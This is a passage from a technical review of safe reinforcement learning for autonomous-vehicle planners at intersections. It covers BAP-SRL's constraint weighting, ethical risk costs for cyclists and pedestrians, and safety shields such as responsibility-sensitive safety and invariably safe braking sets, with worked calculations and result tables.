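| Cyclist | 0 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Car alongside | −1.5 | −0.69 | 0.33 |
| Car behind | −2 | −1.19 | 0.23 |

The same danger therefore counts three times as much in the update when it threatens the cyclist as when it comes from the car behind. PPO then trains on the combined advantage

$$\hat{A}=\frac{\hat{A}^R-\sum_k w_k\lambda_k\hat{A}^{C_k}}{1+\sum_j\lambda_j}$$

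There are six constraints in all, since each of the three road users has one cost for collisions and another for near misses.

The formula has a consequence that the paper doesn't discuss. Because the weight rises with the cost advantage, training responds more strongly to actions that turn out more dangerous than expected than to actions that turn out safer. With a multiplier of 0.5 and no limit exceeded at that step, an action with a cost advantage of 0.5 for the cyclist gets a weight of 0.69, about seven times the 0.10 given to an equally large improvement (an advantage of −0.5).

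The fixed priorities also have less effect as the multipliers grow, so they matter least for limits that were hard to meet in training. With no evidence either way, a multiplier of 0.5 gives the cyclist about five times the weight of the car behind (0.33 against 0.06). At a multiplier of 20, the weights are 0.95 and 0.73.

The calculation is Bayesian only in form. The designers wrote a formula for each term and chose its settings. They did not estimate from data how probable the evidence is when a constraint is critical and when it isn't, which a real application of Bayes' theorem would require.

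The weights also act only during training. Afterwards, the car drives with the policy network alone and does whatever the network learned for each state, so the "instantaneously shifting focus to collision avoidance" that Lian and colleagues describe does not happen in the car. Changing its priorities requires retraining the network.

### The result at one intersection

Lian and colleagues tested BAP-SRL at a single signalised junction in the CARLA simulator, where the ego vehicle had to turn left, turn right or go straight. The cyclist had three possible behaviours, the tailgater followed one metre behind the ego vehicle, and a car alongside could change lanes freely.

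The table gives the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision. TRPO is PPO's predecessor. GradS and CRPO are earlier methods for handling several constraints, both added here to PPO-Lagrangian. GradS drops redundant gradients and picks a direction at random from those that do not conflict. CRPO updates the policy to improve the reward when every limit is met, and otherwise to reduce the violation of one of the limits.

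| Planner | All collisions | With cyclist | With car behind | With car alongside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradS | 46 | 30 | 0 | 16 |
| PPO | 44 | 36 | 0 | 8 |
| CPO | 34.3 | 21.4 | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| TRPO | 30.5 | 22.5 | 0 | 8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| CRPO | 16.5 | 9 | 1 | 6.5 |
| BAP-SRL | 9 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The three planners that hit the cyclist most often were never hit from behind, while every planner that hit the cyclist less often had some rear-end collisions. This may be partly because an episode that ends in a collision with the cyclist can't also end in a rear-end collision. The difference between BAP-SRL's 3 percent rear-end collision rate and plain PPO's zero is also only three collisions. Still, a 34-point drop in cyclist collisions for a 3-point rise in rear-end collisions seems like a good trade, because a driver is much better protected than a cyclist.

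GradS crashed as often as plain PPO, even though it was the method in the comparison most directly aimed at conflicting gradients. This suggests that gradient cancellation may not be the only problem.

BAP-SRL achieved its safety without driving especially slowly. It averaged 13.3 km/h, compared with 11.2 for PPO-Lagrangian and 14.2 for plain PPO. Its ride was the roughest in the comparison, with an average jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of 4.7 m/s³. Lian and colleagues attribute this to the braking that the conflicts require. They may be right, but CRPO averaged 3.3 m/s³, and abrupt braking is risky when someone is a metre behind the car.

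They also describe two crossings in detail. In a left turn with the cyclist who pretends to yield, PPO-Lagrangian accelerated hard at first and then had to brake heavily, while BAP-SRL accelerated more gently and approached at a steady medium speed. On a straight crossing, PPO-Lagrangian hit the cyclist, whereas BAP-SRL slowed slightly and let the cyclist pass. Two chosen examples are weak evidence, but they suggest that the planner learned to arrive more slowly, which is also the best way to stay out of a dilemma zone.

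### How much weight the 9 percent can bear

With so few episodes, the true rate behind the 9 percent could be anywhere from about 5 to 16 percent. The stated 100 episodes per planner also don't match all the results. CPO's figures fit 70 episodes, another variant's fit 99, and CRPO's fit 200. The mismatch doesn't favour any planner, but it does mean that something about the testing went unreported.

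The cyclist figure is more convincing than the total. The gap between BAP-SRL's 2 percent and CRPO's 9 percent is probably not due to chance, at least for these two trained networks, although BAP-SRL's true rate could still be as high as 7 percent.

BAP-SRL's improvement appeared in right turns, where it reached its destination 92 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for CRPO and 66 percent for PPO-Lagrangian. Half of CRPO's collisions happened in right turns. In left turns, BAP-SRL made no visible difference, with a success rate of 92 percent, compared with 89 percent for CRPO and 92 percent for PPO-Lagrangian. It is unclear why right turns were so much harder for the other two methods, and tests at a single junction cannot establish whether the cause was the method or the layout.

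Lian and colleagues removed parts of BAP-SRL to see which ones mattered.

| Version | All collisions | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 9% | 68.3 |
| No evidence term | 18% | 20.2 |
| No prior (neither multiplier nor fixed priority) | 23% | 56.7 |

Without the prior, the planner does no better than ordinary PPO-Lagrangian. The planner earns little reward without the evidence, and Lian and colleagues attribute this to the policy being too cautious to use safe gaps.

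A further test removed only the differences in priority. Collisions doubled to 18 percent, and those with the cyclist rose from 2 to 9 percent. Lian and colleagues conclude that fixed priorities guide the planner to safer compromises. But they equalised the priorities by setting all three to −2, the lowest value. In the worked case above, this cuts the cyclist's weight from 0.69 to 0.23 and leaves the weight of the car behind unchanged. The test therefore compares a planner that gives the cyclist substantial weight with one that gives no road user much weight. It supports the narrower conclusion that more weight on the cyclist means fewer collisions with the cyclist. To find out whether ranking road users helps, they would also have to run a version with all three priorities at 0.

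Training also ended after only about 20 updates of the multipliers, when the planner was still far above its collision limits. It is not known whether the methods would rank the same after longer training, or how any of them would handle a cyclist hidden from view.

### Whose harm the cost measures

The near-miss cost in BAP-SRL measures severity by the ego vehicle's change in velocity. That change is small in a collision with a cyclist, even if the cyclist is badly hurt, so training a planner on this cost alone would do little to make it avoid cyclists.

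The fixed priorities partly compensate for this, but the near-miss limits may cancel that benefit. The settings give these limits as 100, 20 and 20. If they follow the same order as the priorities, the cyclist has the loosest limit. If the ego vehicle drives at 10 m/s straight into a cyclist crossing at 5 m/s, without braking, the near-miss cost reaches only about 30 by the moment of impact. A limit of 100 would therefore rarely bind, and nearly all the cyclist's protection would have to come from the collision cost and the risk penalty in the reward.

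Lian and colleagues took their definition of risk from Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, which handles this point better. Geisslinger and colleagues calculate the change of velocity separately for each party and convert it into harm with

$$H=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{\text{area}}}}$$

H is the estimated probability that a person suffers at least a serious injury, Δv is that person's change of velocity, and c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. The constants were fitted to American crash records, once for people in vehicles and once for pedestrians and cyclists. The estimate excludes age and sex by design.

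Their planner, which doesn't learn to drive, generates many candidate paths at every time step, estimates the risk each one creates for each road user, and chooses the path with the lowest cost. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm, and the planner uses the highest value along the path. It allows a path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk only if there is no alternative. In their example, this rule prevents the car from overtaking a cyclist when it could stay behind.

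The cost combines four ideas about fairness:

$$J_{\text{risk}}=w_B J_B+w_E J_E+w_M J_M-w_B J_R$$

J_B is the average risk over all road users. J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users. J_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1. J_R gives less weight to a risk when the person facing it is responsible for it.

Geisslinger and colleagues compared this ethical planner with a selfish one, which counts only the ego vehicle's risk, and a standard one, which ignores risk. They ran all three through 2,000 simulated scenarios with equal weights on the principles. The 100 highest risks in each group were clearly lower for pedestrians and cyclists under the ethical planner than under the selfish one, and about the same for the ego vehicle. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced the most risk under every planner.

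The evaluation's weak point is that it judges the planner by the same risk estimates the planner minimises. When Geisslinger and colleagues added up the harm from actual collisions in the simulation, the ethical and selfish planners caused about the same harm to pedestrians and cyclists. They attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of collisions. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the evidence for the main benefit still depends on the model. The simulated traffic also didn't react to the car, so they left the responsibility term out of the test.

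### A learned planner with an ethical cost

Li and Okhrin (2025) turned three of these terms into a cost for safe reinforcement learning in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, leaving out responsibility. Their planner, EthicAR, uses a Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic with a memory of recent steps, so it can distinguish a cyclist who has just slowed from one who has been waiting. It chooses a target speed, a sideways position and a time in which to reach them, and conventional controllers steer and brake.

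Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, and most steps have a cost close to zero. Li and Okhrin therefore trained the planner more often on the steps where the network's estimates of reward or cost had been furthest off. Without this, the planner didn't reliably learn to keep to its limit.

They trained it on 1,300 scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, recorded in six American cities, and tested it on 75 others. The table shows the average estimated risk in the tests with the strictest cost limit. The standard planner has no risk cost.

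| Planner | Risk to others | Risk to the ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Ethical cost as a penalty in the reward | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| EthicAR with a selfish cost | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| EthicAR with the ethical cost | 0.071 | 0.029 |

The risk to others fell by more than four-fifths, but most of that reduction had little to do with ethics. The selfish version, trained only to protect itself, achieved nine-tenths of it, presumably because avoiding a collision spares both parties. At a looser limit of 0.75, the selfish version achieved about three-quarters of the reduction. The choice of algorithm also mattered. In a version without memory, the ethical cost left other people at higher risk than the selfish one at all three limits.

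Li and Okhrin draw attention to the last column, where the ethical planner is safer for its own passengers than the selfish one at the two tighter limits. At the loosest limit, the selfish planner is safer for its own passengers.

In one test scene, the ego vehicle followed a cyclist on a two-way road, with a queue of oncoming cars in the other lane. The standard planner steered slightly to one side, which made the time-to-collision infinite, and then passed the cyclist with very little room. EthicAR stayed behind the cyclist. In another scene, the ego vehicle had to turn left across the path of an oncoming car that was also turning. The standard planner let the other car go first but got so close to it that the time-to-collision fell to 0.4 seconds.

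EthicAR's cost gives pedestrians and cyclists no extra weight, although its reward deducts 15 points for hitting one of them and 10 for hitting a vehicle. Li and Okhrin say that extra weight would be simple to add. As with Geisslinger and colleagues, the main results are estimated risks, not collisions. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), Li and Okhrin's revision of the EthicAR paper, adds a more tangible result, with 25 to 45 percent fewer conflicts in two benchmarks with reacting traffic, over five training runs.

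### The danger as other people see it

These planners estimate everyone's risk from the information available to the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle's path may be certain from its own viewpoint even though the driver it is about to overtake hasn't noticed it. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) therefore gave a planner two risk estimates for each possible collision, one from the ego vehicle's viewpoint and one that allows for the other road user's uncertainty about the car's next move.

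They compared an egoistic planner, which minimises the first estimate, an altruistic one, which minimises the second, and a collective one, which minimises their average. Of the 683 simulated scenarios, 547 were at T-junctions. In one left turn, the egoistic planner pulled out ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the other two waited.

Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one raised the risk to the ego vehicle by 7.5 to 8.7 percent and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. The altruistic planner, which gives no weight to the safety of the car's own passengers, did worst overall because it put the ego vehicle in much more danger and hardly improved on the collective planner for anyone else.

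The simulated road users didn't react, and Tolksdorf and colleagues set these users' uncertainty by hand at one of three levels, because few models yet exist of what other people expect a car to do. The percentages depend on those choices. The idea is still sound, and it is well suited to intersections, where cyclists often decide what to do based on whether a car looks like it will stop.

### Who should bear the risk

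Goodall (2014) concluded in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* that some of an automated car's decisions before a crash have a moral component and that there is no obvious way to encode human morals in software. Designers of planners that weigh several objectives still make a moral choice, because every set of weights favours some road users over others.

An invented case shows how the main positions differ. A cyclist has run a red light, and the car can brake hard or gently. The figures are expected serious injuries per 10,000 such events.

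| | Brake hard | Brake gently |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 20 | 40 |
| Driver behind | 15 | 2 |
| Passenger | 15 | 3 |
| Total | 50 | 45 |
| Highest individual risk | 20 | 40 |
| Total, with the cyclist counted double | 70 | 85 |
| Total, with the cyclist's risk halved for running the light | 40 | 25 |

The car should brake gently if the aim is to minimize total harm or if the risk to rule-breakers counts for less, but hard if the aim is to protect whoever would be worst off or to give priority to unprotected road users.

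**Least total harm.** This rule injures the fewest people and treats an injury as equally bad whoever suffers it, but it doesn't account for how the risk is distributed. In the example, it doubles the cyclist's risk to spare two people in cars a much smaller risk. Because cyclists are easily hurt and few in number, the same thing could happen to them at every junction. A defender can answer that people who didn't know whether they would be on the bicycle or in the car would all choose the rule with the lowest total harm. That argument is good for someone who cycles on some days and drives on others, but weaker for someone who never uses a car.

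*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) recounts a 2016 finding by Bonnefon and colleagues that people favour the least total harm in the abstract but resist it when they or their families would be the ones harmed. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to sell cars that protect the buyer, as Geisslinger and colleagues point out. *The Ethical Decision Head* regards the inconsistency as a feature of human morality and proposes training cars on people's judgements. If most of those people imagine themselves as the driver, though, the cars will learn to favour the driver over the cyclist.

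Geisslinger and colleagues trace the rule of protecting the worst off to the philosopher John Rawls. It prevents the sacrifice of one person for many small gains, but taken literally it accepts any increase in total risk that lowers the highest individual risk. If hard braking raised the risk to the driver behind and the passenger to 39 each, the rule would still choose it over leaving one person at 40, although the total would more than double. Their planner uses a more extreme version that considers the worst possible harm and ignores how likely it is, even though a death is possible on almost any street with a pedestrian on it.

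They reply by making it one term among several, so that the other terms limit its influence. This is sensible engineering, but the moral question then becomes how to weight the terms. Tolksdorf and colleagues report an objection by Kirchmair and Paulo that the planner takes some principles out of context and that these can directly oppose each other. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their tests, which is still a choice, and left the real values to a future social consensus.

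**Priority to the unprotected.** BAP-SRL's fixed priorities put unprotected road users first. If the planner measures harm properly, it already accounts for the cyclist's greater vulnerability, and an extra weight counts that vulnerability twice. In the example, doubling the weight on harm to the cyclist leads to five more injuries per 10,000 events.

It seems fair for car occupants to carry more of the risk, because cars bring nearly all of the lethal energy to the street and their occupants get most of the benefit. Geisslinger and colleagues build this in by assigning every motor vehicle a small share of responsibility according to its mass. They also cite a European Commission expert group that wants pedestrians and cyclists to be about as well protected as other road users. Counting everyone equally didn't achieve this in their simulations. Of the four views, this one looks like the strongest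 standard for judging a planner, provided that less protected road users get higher priority. BAP-SRL's priorities depend partly on a road user's position instead, and a motorcyclist in the place of the car behind would need a very different value from −2.

Road users have to rely on each other to follow the rules, and pedestrians who know a car will always stop might step in front of it on purpose. Geisslinger and colleagues would therefore give less weight to the risk to someone who causes the danger. Their method calculates the area each person could legally reach in the next few seconds and treats a collision outside it as that person's responsibility.

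The philosopher Antti Kauppinen has pointed out that moral responsibility is complicated. Geisslinger and colleagues illustrate his point by contrasting a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly with one who is running for their life. A car can't distinguish between the two, and it can't determine whether the cyclist saw the red light. They reply that no system will have perfect information, and that the discount must always stay below 100 percent so that the planner gives some weight to everyone's safety.

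As printed, the average risk J_B and the responsibility term J_R can together reward the planner for putting a person in more danger. J_B divides each person's risk by the number of road users, but J_R doesn't. With five road users, a person's risk has a weight of 0.2 in J_B. If that person is half responsible, J_R subtracts 0.5, so the combined weight is negative. Dividing J_R by the number of road users would fix the mistake.

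BAP-SRL does the opposite of discounting. Its simulated cyclist often runs a red light and has the highest priority in every episode.

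## Checks that can overrule the learned planner

A constraint on training limits how often a planner crashes on average, but doesn't guarantee that its next action is safe. A shield checks each action the planner proposes while the car is driving. It uses a model of the car and the other road users, and overrides any action it can't verify as safe under that model.

The guarantee follows by induction. An action passes only if every state it could lead to is safe and has at least one further action that would pass. A car that starts with a safe action available will therefore always have another. The check may reject some safe actions, but it must never approve an unsafe one. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found 47 studies that use checks of this kind, for drones, power grids and robot arms as well as cars.

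### Masking, replacement and projection

Suppose the planner at a junction has a 60 percent chance of choosing to go, a 30 percent chance of creeping forward and a 10 percent chance of braking. If the check finds that going is unsafe, it can mask that action, so that the planner chooses only between creeping and braking. Alternatively, it can let the planner choose, then either replace an unsafe choice with a fallback such as braking or project it to the nearest safe action, which here is creeping.

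| What the check does | Go | Creep | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Masks | 0 | 75% | 25% |
| Replaces with braking | 0 | 30% | 70% |
| Projects to the nearest safe action | 0 | 90% | 10% |

Masking requires the check to test every action in advance, so it suits a short list of manoeuvres better than continuous steering and throttle. Replacement needs only one known safe action. Projection stays closest to the planner's proposal, but it puts the car at the edge of what is safe, which can leave fewer safe actions at the next step. Leng and colleagues correct unsafe actions in a way that resembles projection, but without the guarantee of safety.

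Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues compared the three methods on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated drone, with five learning algorithms and ten training runs for each. None of the methods allowed a safety violation. On the drone, replacement earned the most reward on average, while projection sometimes failed because small rounding errors left its optimisation problem without a solution. Neither task includes other people, whose behaviour is the main difficulty at a junction.

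### Responsibility-sensitive safety

A check needs a criterion for which actions are safe. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which turns the legal duty of reasonable care into formulas. They developed it at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems.

For one car following another, RSS asks how large the gap must be if the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can:

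$$d_{\min}=\max\left(0,\ v_r\rho+\frac{a\rho^2}{2}+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during its response time ρ, then brakes at b_min or harder. The front car brakes no harder than b_max.

Suppose one car follows another, both at 10 m/s. In the assumed worst case, the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 0.5-second response time and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 5.25 metres while it responds and reaches 11 m/s, then needs another 15.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 6.25 metres. The required gap is 5.25 + 15.1 − 6.25, or about 14 metres.

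If the gap between two cars becomes shorter than the safe distance, the rear car has to start braking within its response time and keep braking until the gap is safe again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to confirm that cars following this rule never collide in the model.

The proof holds only for the assumed numbers. If the rear car is on a wet patch and can brake at only 3 m/s², the gap has to be 19 metres. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines such variations in vehicles and roads, and concludes that allowing for the worst of them may severely restrict what the car can do and that in some situations safety can't be guaranteed.

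The formula also assumes that the front vehicle can brake harder than the rear one. *Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving* points out that RSS doesn't cover the opposite case. Suppose a car at 20 m/s, braking at 8 m/s², follows a lorry at 10 m/s that can brake at only 2 m/s². With a response time of 0.5 seconds and no acceleration, the formula gives a gap of 10 metres. But the car would close in by 15 metres before their speeds matched, so it hits the lorry while both are still moving.

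At a junction, RSS adds rules about priority. A car without priority must be able to stop before it enters the other car's route. The car with priority can drive normally, but it must brake, even on a green light, if somebody is already in its way and there is room to stop.

### Reachable sets and invariably safe braking sets

RSS gives a formula for each kind of encounter. Reachability analysis instead calculates every position that another road user could occupy at each future moment, within limits such as a maximum acceleration. A plan passes if it keeps the ego vehicle clear of all these positions. Matthias Althoff, who works on the method at the Technical University of Munich, says in Faszination Forschung's *Looking into the Future* (2022) that the method considers "everything that other road users could do".

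The plan must also end in a safe state, because a car that avoids collisions throughout the plan may still hit someone just after it ends. In *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek and Althoff (2018) therefore define the invariably safe set, which contains the states from which a car can avoid collisions indefinitely. They start from a clearly safe state, in which the car is stopped behind a stopped vehicle, and work backwards. Any state from which the car can reach a safe state without a collision is also safe.

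Calculating the whole set takes too long for a moving car, so Pek and Althoff calculate two parts of it. In the invariably safe braking set, the car keeps to the speed limit and stays far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop even if that vehicle brakes fully. The other part contains states from which the car can swerve safely into the next lane. The computing time grows only in proportion to the number of road users.

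The braking distance is similar to the one in RSS, except that the ego vehicle doesn't accelerate during the response time and then brakes as hard as it can. For two cars travelling at 10 m/s that both brake at 8 m/s², with a response time of 0.5 seconds, the gap is 5 metres instead of the 14 metres under RSS. Most of the difference comes from the ego vehicle's harder braking.

In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff use formal methods to check each planned path while the car is driving. Their framework accounts for measurement errors and uncertain behaviour, and provides for fail-safe operation.

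### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h(s) is positive while the car has safety margin left and zero at the edge of safety. The check limits how fast the margin may shrink:

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(s),\qquad \alpha>0$$

The margin can shrink quickly while it is large but can't fall below zero. For a car at speed v and distance d from a stop line, a suitable function is h = d − v²/(2b), the distance left to the line if the car brakes to a stop at deceleration b. The condition requires braking of at least b(1 − αh/v). With b = 4 m/s² and α = 0.5 per second, a car 20 metres from the line at 10 m/s has a margin of 7.5 metres and must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. The required braking rises to 4 m/s² as the margin approaches zero.

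This condition works well with projection because, for many vehicle models, finding the nearest action that satisfies it is a standard problem that computers solve quickly. But Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues note that it is hard to find a function h for a scene with several moving people.

### Two intersection experiments from 2022

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff (2022) tested masking at three junctions in Aachen. They took about 4,800 recorded traffic scenes, removed one car from each and had a PPO planner make that car's journey. The planner chose from 63 combinations of lane, direction and acceleration, usually every 0.4 seconds.

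The check has a lane part, which applies the invariably safe braking set, and an intersection part, which covers conflict zones. A conflict zone is the stretch of the ego vehicle's lane that another vehicle's possible route crosses. The check finds the earliest time the other vehicle could reach the zone and bars the ego vehicle from it from then on. An oncoming car 40 metres away at 10 m/s would arrive in 4 seconds at constant speed. If it might accelerate at 8 m/s², the limit in this experiment, the ego vehicle has about 2.2 seconds to clear the zone.

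The table shows the percentage of test scenes in which the car reached its goal, followed by the percentage in which it caused a collision.

| Check | Bendplatz | Frankenburg | Heckstraße |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9 / 4.1 | 44.4 / 7.2 | 75.0 / 1.4 |
| Lane part only | 75.8 / 1.9 | 54.6 / 4.6 | 71.2 / 2.4 |
| Intersection part only | 43.3 / 4.5 | 30.4 / 4.9 | 51.7 / 2.4 |
| Both | 29.9 / 0 | 25.3 / 0 | 28.8 / 0 |

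The full check eliminated collisions, but the car completed fewer than a third of its journeys. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff attribute the low completion rate to the cautious assumptions. They left out a fourth junction because the car mostly stopped there when the planner used the check.

The zero-collision result also has limits. The scenes contained no pedestrians, cyclists or blocked views, and the planner received exact positions. The evaluation left out scenes that started in an unsafe state and didn't count rear-end collisions caused by other drivers. One of the two escape manoeuvres is to accelerate out of the junction at 8 m/s². That would take a car from rest to 100 km/h in 3.5 seconds, which most cars can't do.

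In *Safe and Rule-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving at Intersections*, Zhang, Kacem and colleagues (2022) used a check that could replace the planner's action. They simulated a junction without signs or lights, where drivers give way to traffic from the right. The planner could drive at 5 m/s, creep at 1 m/s or brake. If the situation was dangerous under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rules and the planner didn't brake, the check braked for it. They tested each version in 2,000 episodes and also rewarded every version for giving way.

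| Version | Reached goal | Collided | Failed to give way |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 97.1% | 2.9% | 9.6% |
| Penalty for unsafe choices, no override | 88.2% | 11.7% | 28.2% |
| Override, no penalty | 96.4% | 0 | 4.5% |
| Override and penalty | 98.6% | 0 | 2.6% |

The true collision rate with the override could still be as high as 0.15 percent, by the rule of three. Using the penalty without the override quadrupled collisions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the planner learned to keep driving when the car was already past the stop line, to escape the penalty. That explanation is doubtful because, as they define it, the penalty also stops when the planner brakes.

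This check hardly slowed the car down, unlike the one in Aachen. The two tests differ in many ways, but their assumptions about other drivers probably explain much of the gap. Zhang and colleagues simulated only cars, all of which obeyed the priority rule, and the ego vehicle never exceeded 18 km/h. The check in Aachen had to allow for drivers who ignore priority and accelerate hard into the junction.

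### Three premises and three road users

The guarantee holds only if, until the manoeuvre is over, other road users stay within the assumed limits, the car perceives them correctly, and a safe fallback always exists. *Enhancing motion safety by identifying safety-critical passageways* deals with plans whose assumptions fail halfway through. It marks a point of no return and a later point of guaranteed arrival and, before the car sets off, tries to shorten the stretch between them.

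A pedestrian at the kerb, 1 metre from the lane, can reach it within half a second only if they are already moving at about 2 m/s, a slow jog. From a standstill, they would need to accelerate at 8 m/s², and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite an estimate of 3.09 m/s² for the sprinter Usain Bolt. Their example assumes that a pedestrian accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second, then brakes at the same rate. Someone standing still can then travel 50 centimetres before stopping again, while someone already jogging at 2 m/s can travel 3.5 metres. With these settings, the jogger triggers the check but a person standing 1 metre from the lane does not, so the car has to detect almost at once that a standing person has set off.

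The fallback may also fail. Suppose the check assumes that the pedestrian could always be in the lane half a second from now, and that the car responds in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s². At 10 m/s, the car needs 8.25 metres to stop, but its front bumper can pass the pedestrian in time only if it is within 5 metres of them. Between those distances, the car is in a dilemma zone, where it can neither stop nor pass in time. The zone disappears at speeds below 4.8 m/s, or 17 km/h. If the check must also prevent the pedestrian from walking into the side of a car 4.5 metres long, no speed eliminates the zone, and the car has to stop or move over.

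RSS avoids this problem with rules about who has priority. On a road where cars have priority, the car may assume that a pedestrian on the pavement will stay there. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car isn't responsible under RSS. This lets traffic move, but it doesn't protect that pedestrian.

**Hidden cyclists.** A check can't calculate the reachable positions of someone the car hasn't detected, so it has to assume that people may be hidden. Pek and Althoff place imaginary stationary obstacles at the edge of the car's view, which ensures the car can stop within the distance it can see. This protects against stationary hazards, such as a fallen tree round a bend, but not against a cyclist who rides out from behind a building.

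RSS instead assumes that someone may be coming out of every hidden place at up to a set speed. Suppose a car waiting at the edge of a cycle path must travel 6.5 metres to clear it. Accelerating at 2 m/s², it takes about 2.5 seconds. The car therefore needs to see about 13 metres of the path before it sets off if cyclists ride at up to 5 m/s, or 18 metres if they ride at up to 7 m/s. Under RSS, anyone riding faster than the assumed speed counts as "unreasonable" and the car may ignore the possibility, so whoever sets that speed decides which cyclists the guarantee covers.

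If a building blocks the view, the car can creep forward to see more. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff cite a finding by Isele and others that planners with a creeping action did best at junctions with blocked views. But the front of the car may have to enter the cycle path before its sensors can detect anyone riding along it, and stopping there is no longer a fallback that keeps the cyclist safe.

*Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025) argues that avoiding every possible hidden road user may be infeasible, or may make the car far too cautious. It instead proposes a certificate that keeps the long-term probability of harm from hidden road users within a chosen tolerance. *Enhancing Safety for Autonomous Agents in Partly Concealed Urban Traffic Environments* (Haritz, Wanke and Liebig, 2024) combines a shield with a planner that receives only what the car can perceive. It reports better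 safety than several other planners at a competitive average speed.

The ego vehicle can follow every rule and still be hit from behind by a tailgater. In the earlier example, both cars were travelling at 10 m/s with 1 metre between them and a cyclist 8 metres ahead. Under RSS, the driver behind should have left a gap of 14 metres and is therefore responsible for any rear-end collision. The ego vehicle's only duty to that driver is not to brake harder than the assumed maximum.

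Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered asking the front car to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind, but rejected the idea because the car might have to brake for someone ahead at the same time. RSS calculates a separate limit on the car's acceleration for each road user and applies the strictest. This method is quick and never produces a contradiction, but it works only because the calculation leaves out the danger to the front car from behind.

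A check could also protect the driver behind, but the ego vehicle would need much more room to stop. If that driver reacts after 1 second and then brakes at 6 m/s², the cars avoid a collision only if the ego vehicle brakes at no more than 1.5 m/s². It then needs 33 metres to stop from 10 m/s, or about 8 metres from 5 m/s. With a tailgater this close, the safe response is to slow down gently long before anyone appears ahead. Swerving may also help, and Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* allows the car to cross lane markings to avoid a sudden obstacle if this doesn't cause another collision.

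### Do worst-case assumptions freeze the car?

The planner in Aachen is good evidence for the objection that worst-case assumptions stop the car from moving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raise the same objection. If the car ahead could stop instantly, the 14-metre gap would have to be 20 metres. If a hidden car could be travelling at any speed, the ego vehicle could never pull out past a building.

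To be less cautious, some checks assume that other people behave reasonably and mostly lawfully. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff also expect that adding traffic rules to their check would make it less cautious. Under these assumptions, the guarantee no longer covers collisions that other people cause by breaking the rules. Pek told Inverse, "You're 100 percent safe against legal safety", which according to the article excludes malicious driving such as deliberately steering into traffic.

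Checks that assume other road users follow the rules also fail to account for much ordinary bad driving. The cyclist that Lian and colleagues simulated, for example, often runs red lights. A check that relied on the light would let the car go and could respond only after the cyclist had moved. Even a driver who means to obey the law won't give way to a car they haven't seen.

Another answer is to allow actions with a small risk. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019) did this for a left turn where another car and a pedestrian behaved unpredictably. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) used predictions about other vehicles to restrict what a planner could try at an intersection.

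It makes a large difference whether the risk limit covers a single decision or the whole crossing. A 15-second crossing with 20 decisions a second contains 300 decisions. If each carried an independent risk of 0.1 percent, the risk for the whole crossing would be 26 percent. The probabilities also have to be right for rare behaviour, where there is least data. Computing time can also be a problem. *Safe Deep Q-Network for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection* (2021) describes an earlier method with probabilistic guarantees as too slow for driving, because its computing time rose steeply with the number of road users.

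A planner might also learn to work within a strict check if it trains with one. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this in small grid worlds. In one, where agents could slip into lava, those whose shields capped the risk at 1 or 0.1 percent earned high rewards early and had few accidents. An agent without a shield learned the task reasonably well but had accidents throughout training. In another grid world, a shield that allowed no risk from a moving adversary left the agent free to learn the route, and it reached the goal quickly.

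Those worlds are small enough for a computer to calculate the risk of every action in every state, which isn't possible for a busy junction. The planner in Aachen also trained with its check from the start and still got stuck. Training can teach a planner to use the remaining actions better, but it can't let the planner enter a gap in traffic that the check has ruled out. The assumption of lawful behaviour therefore probably does most to keep the car moving, because it excludes some dangers to pedestrians and cyclists from the guarantee.

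### Does the planner come to rely on the check?

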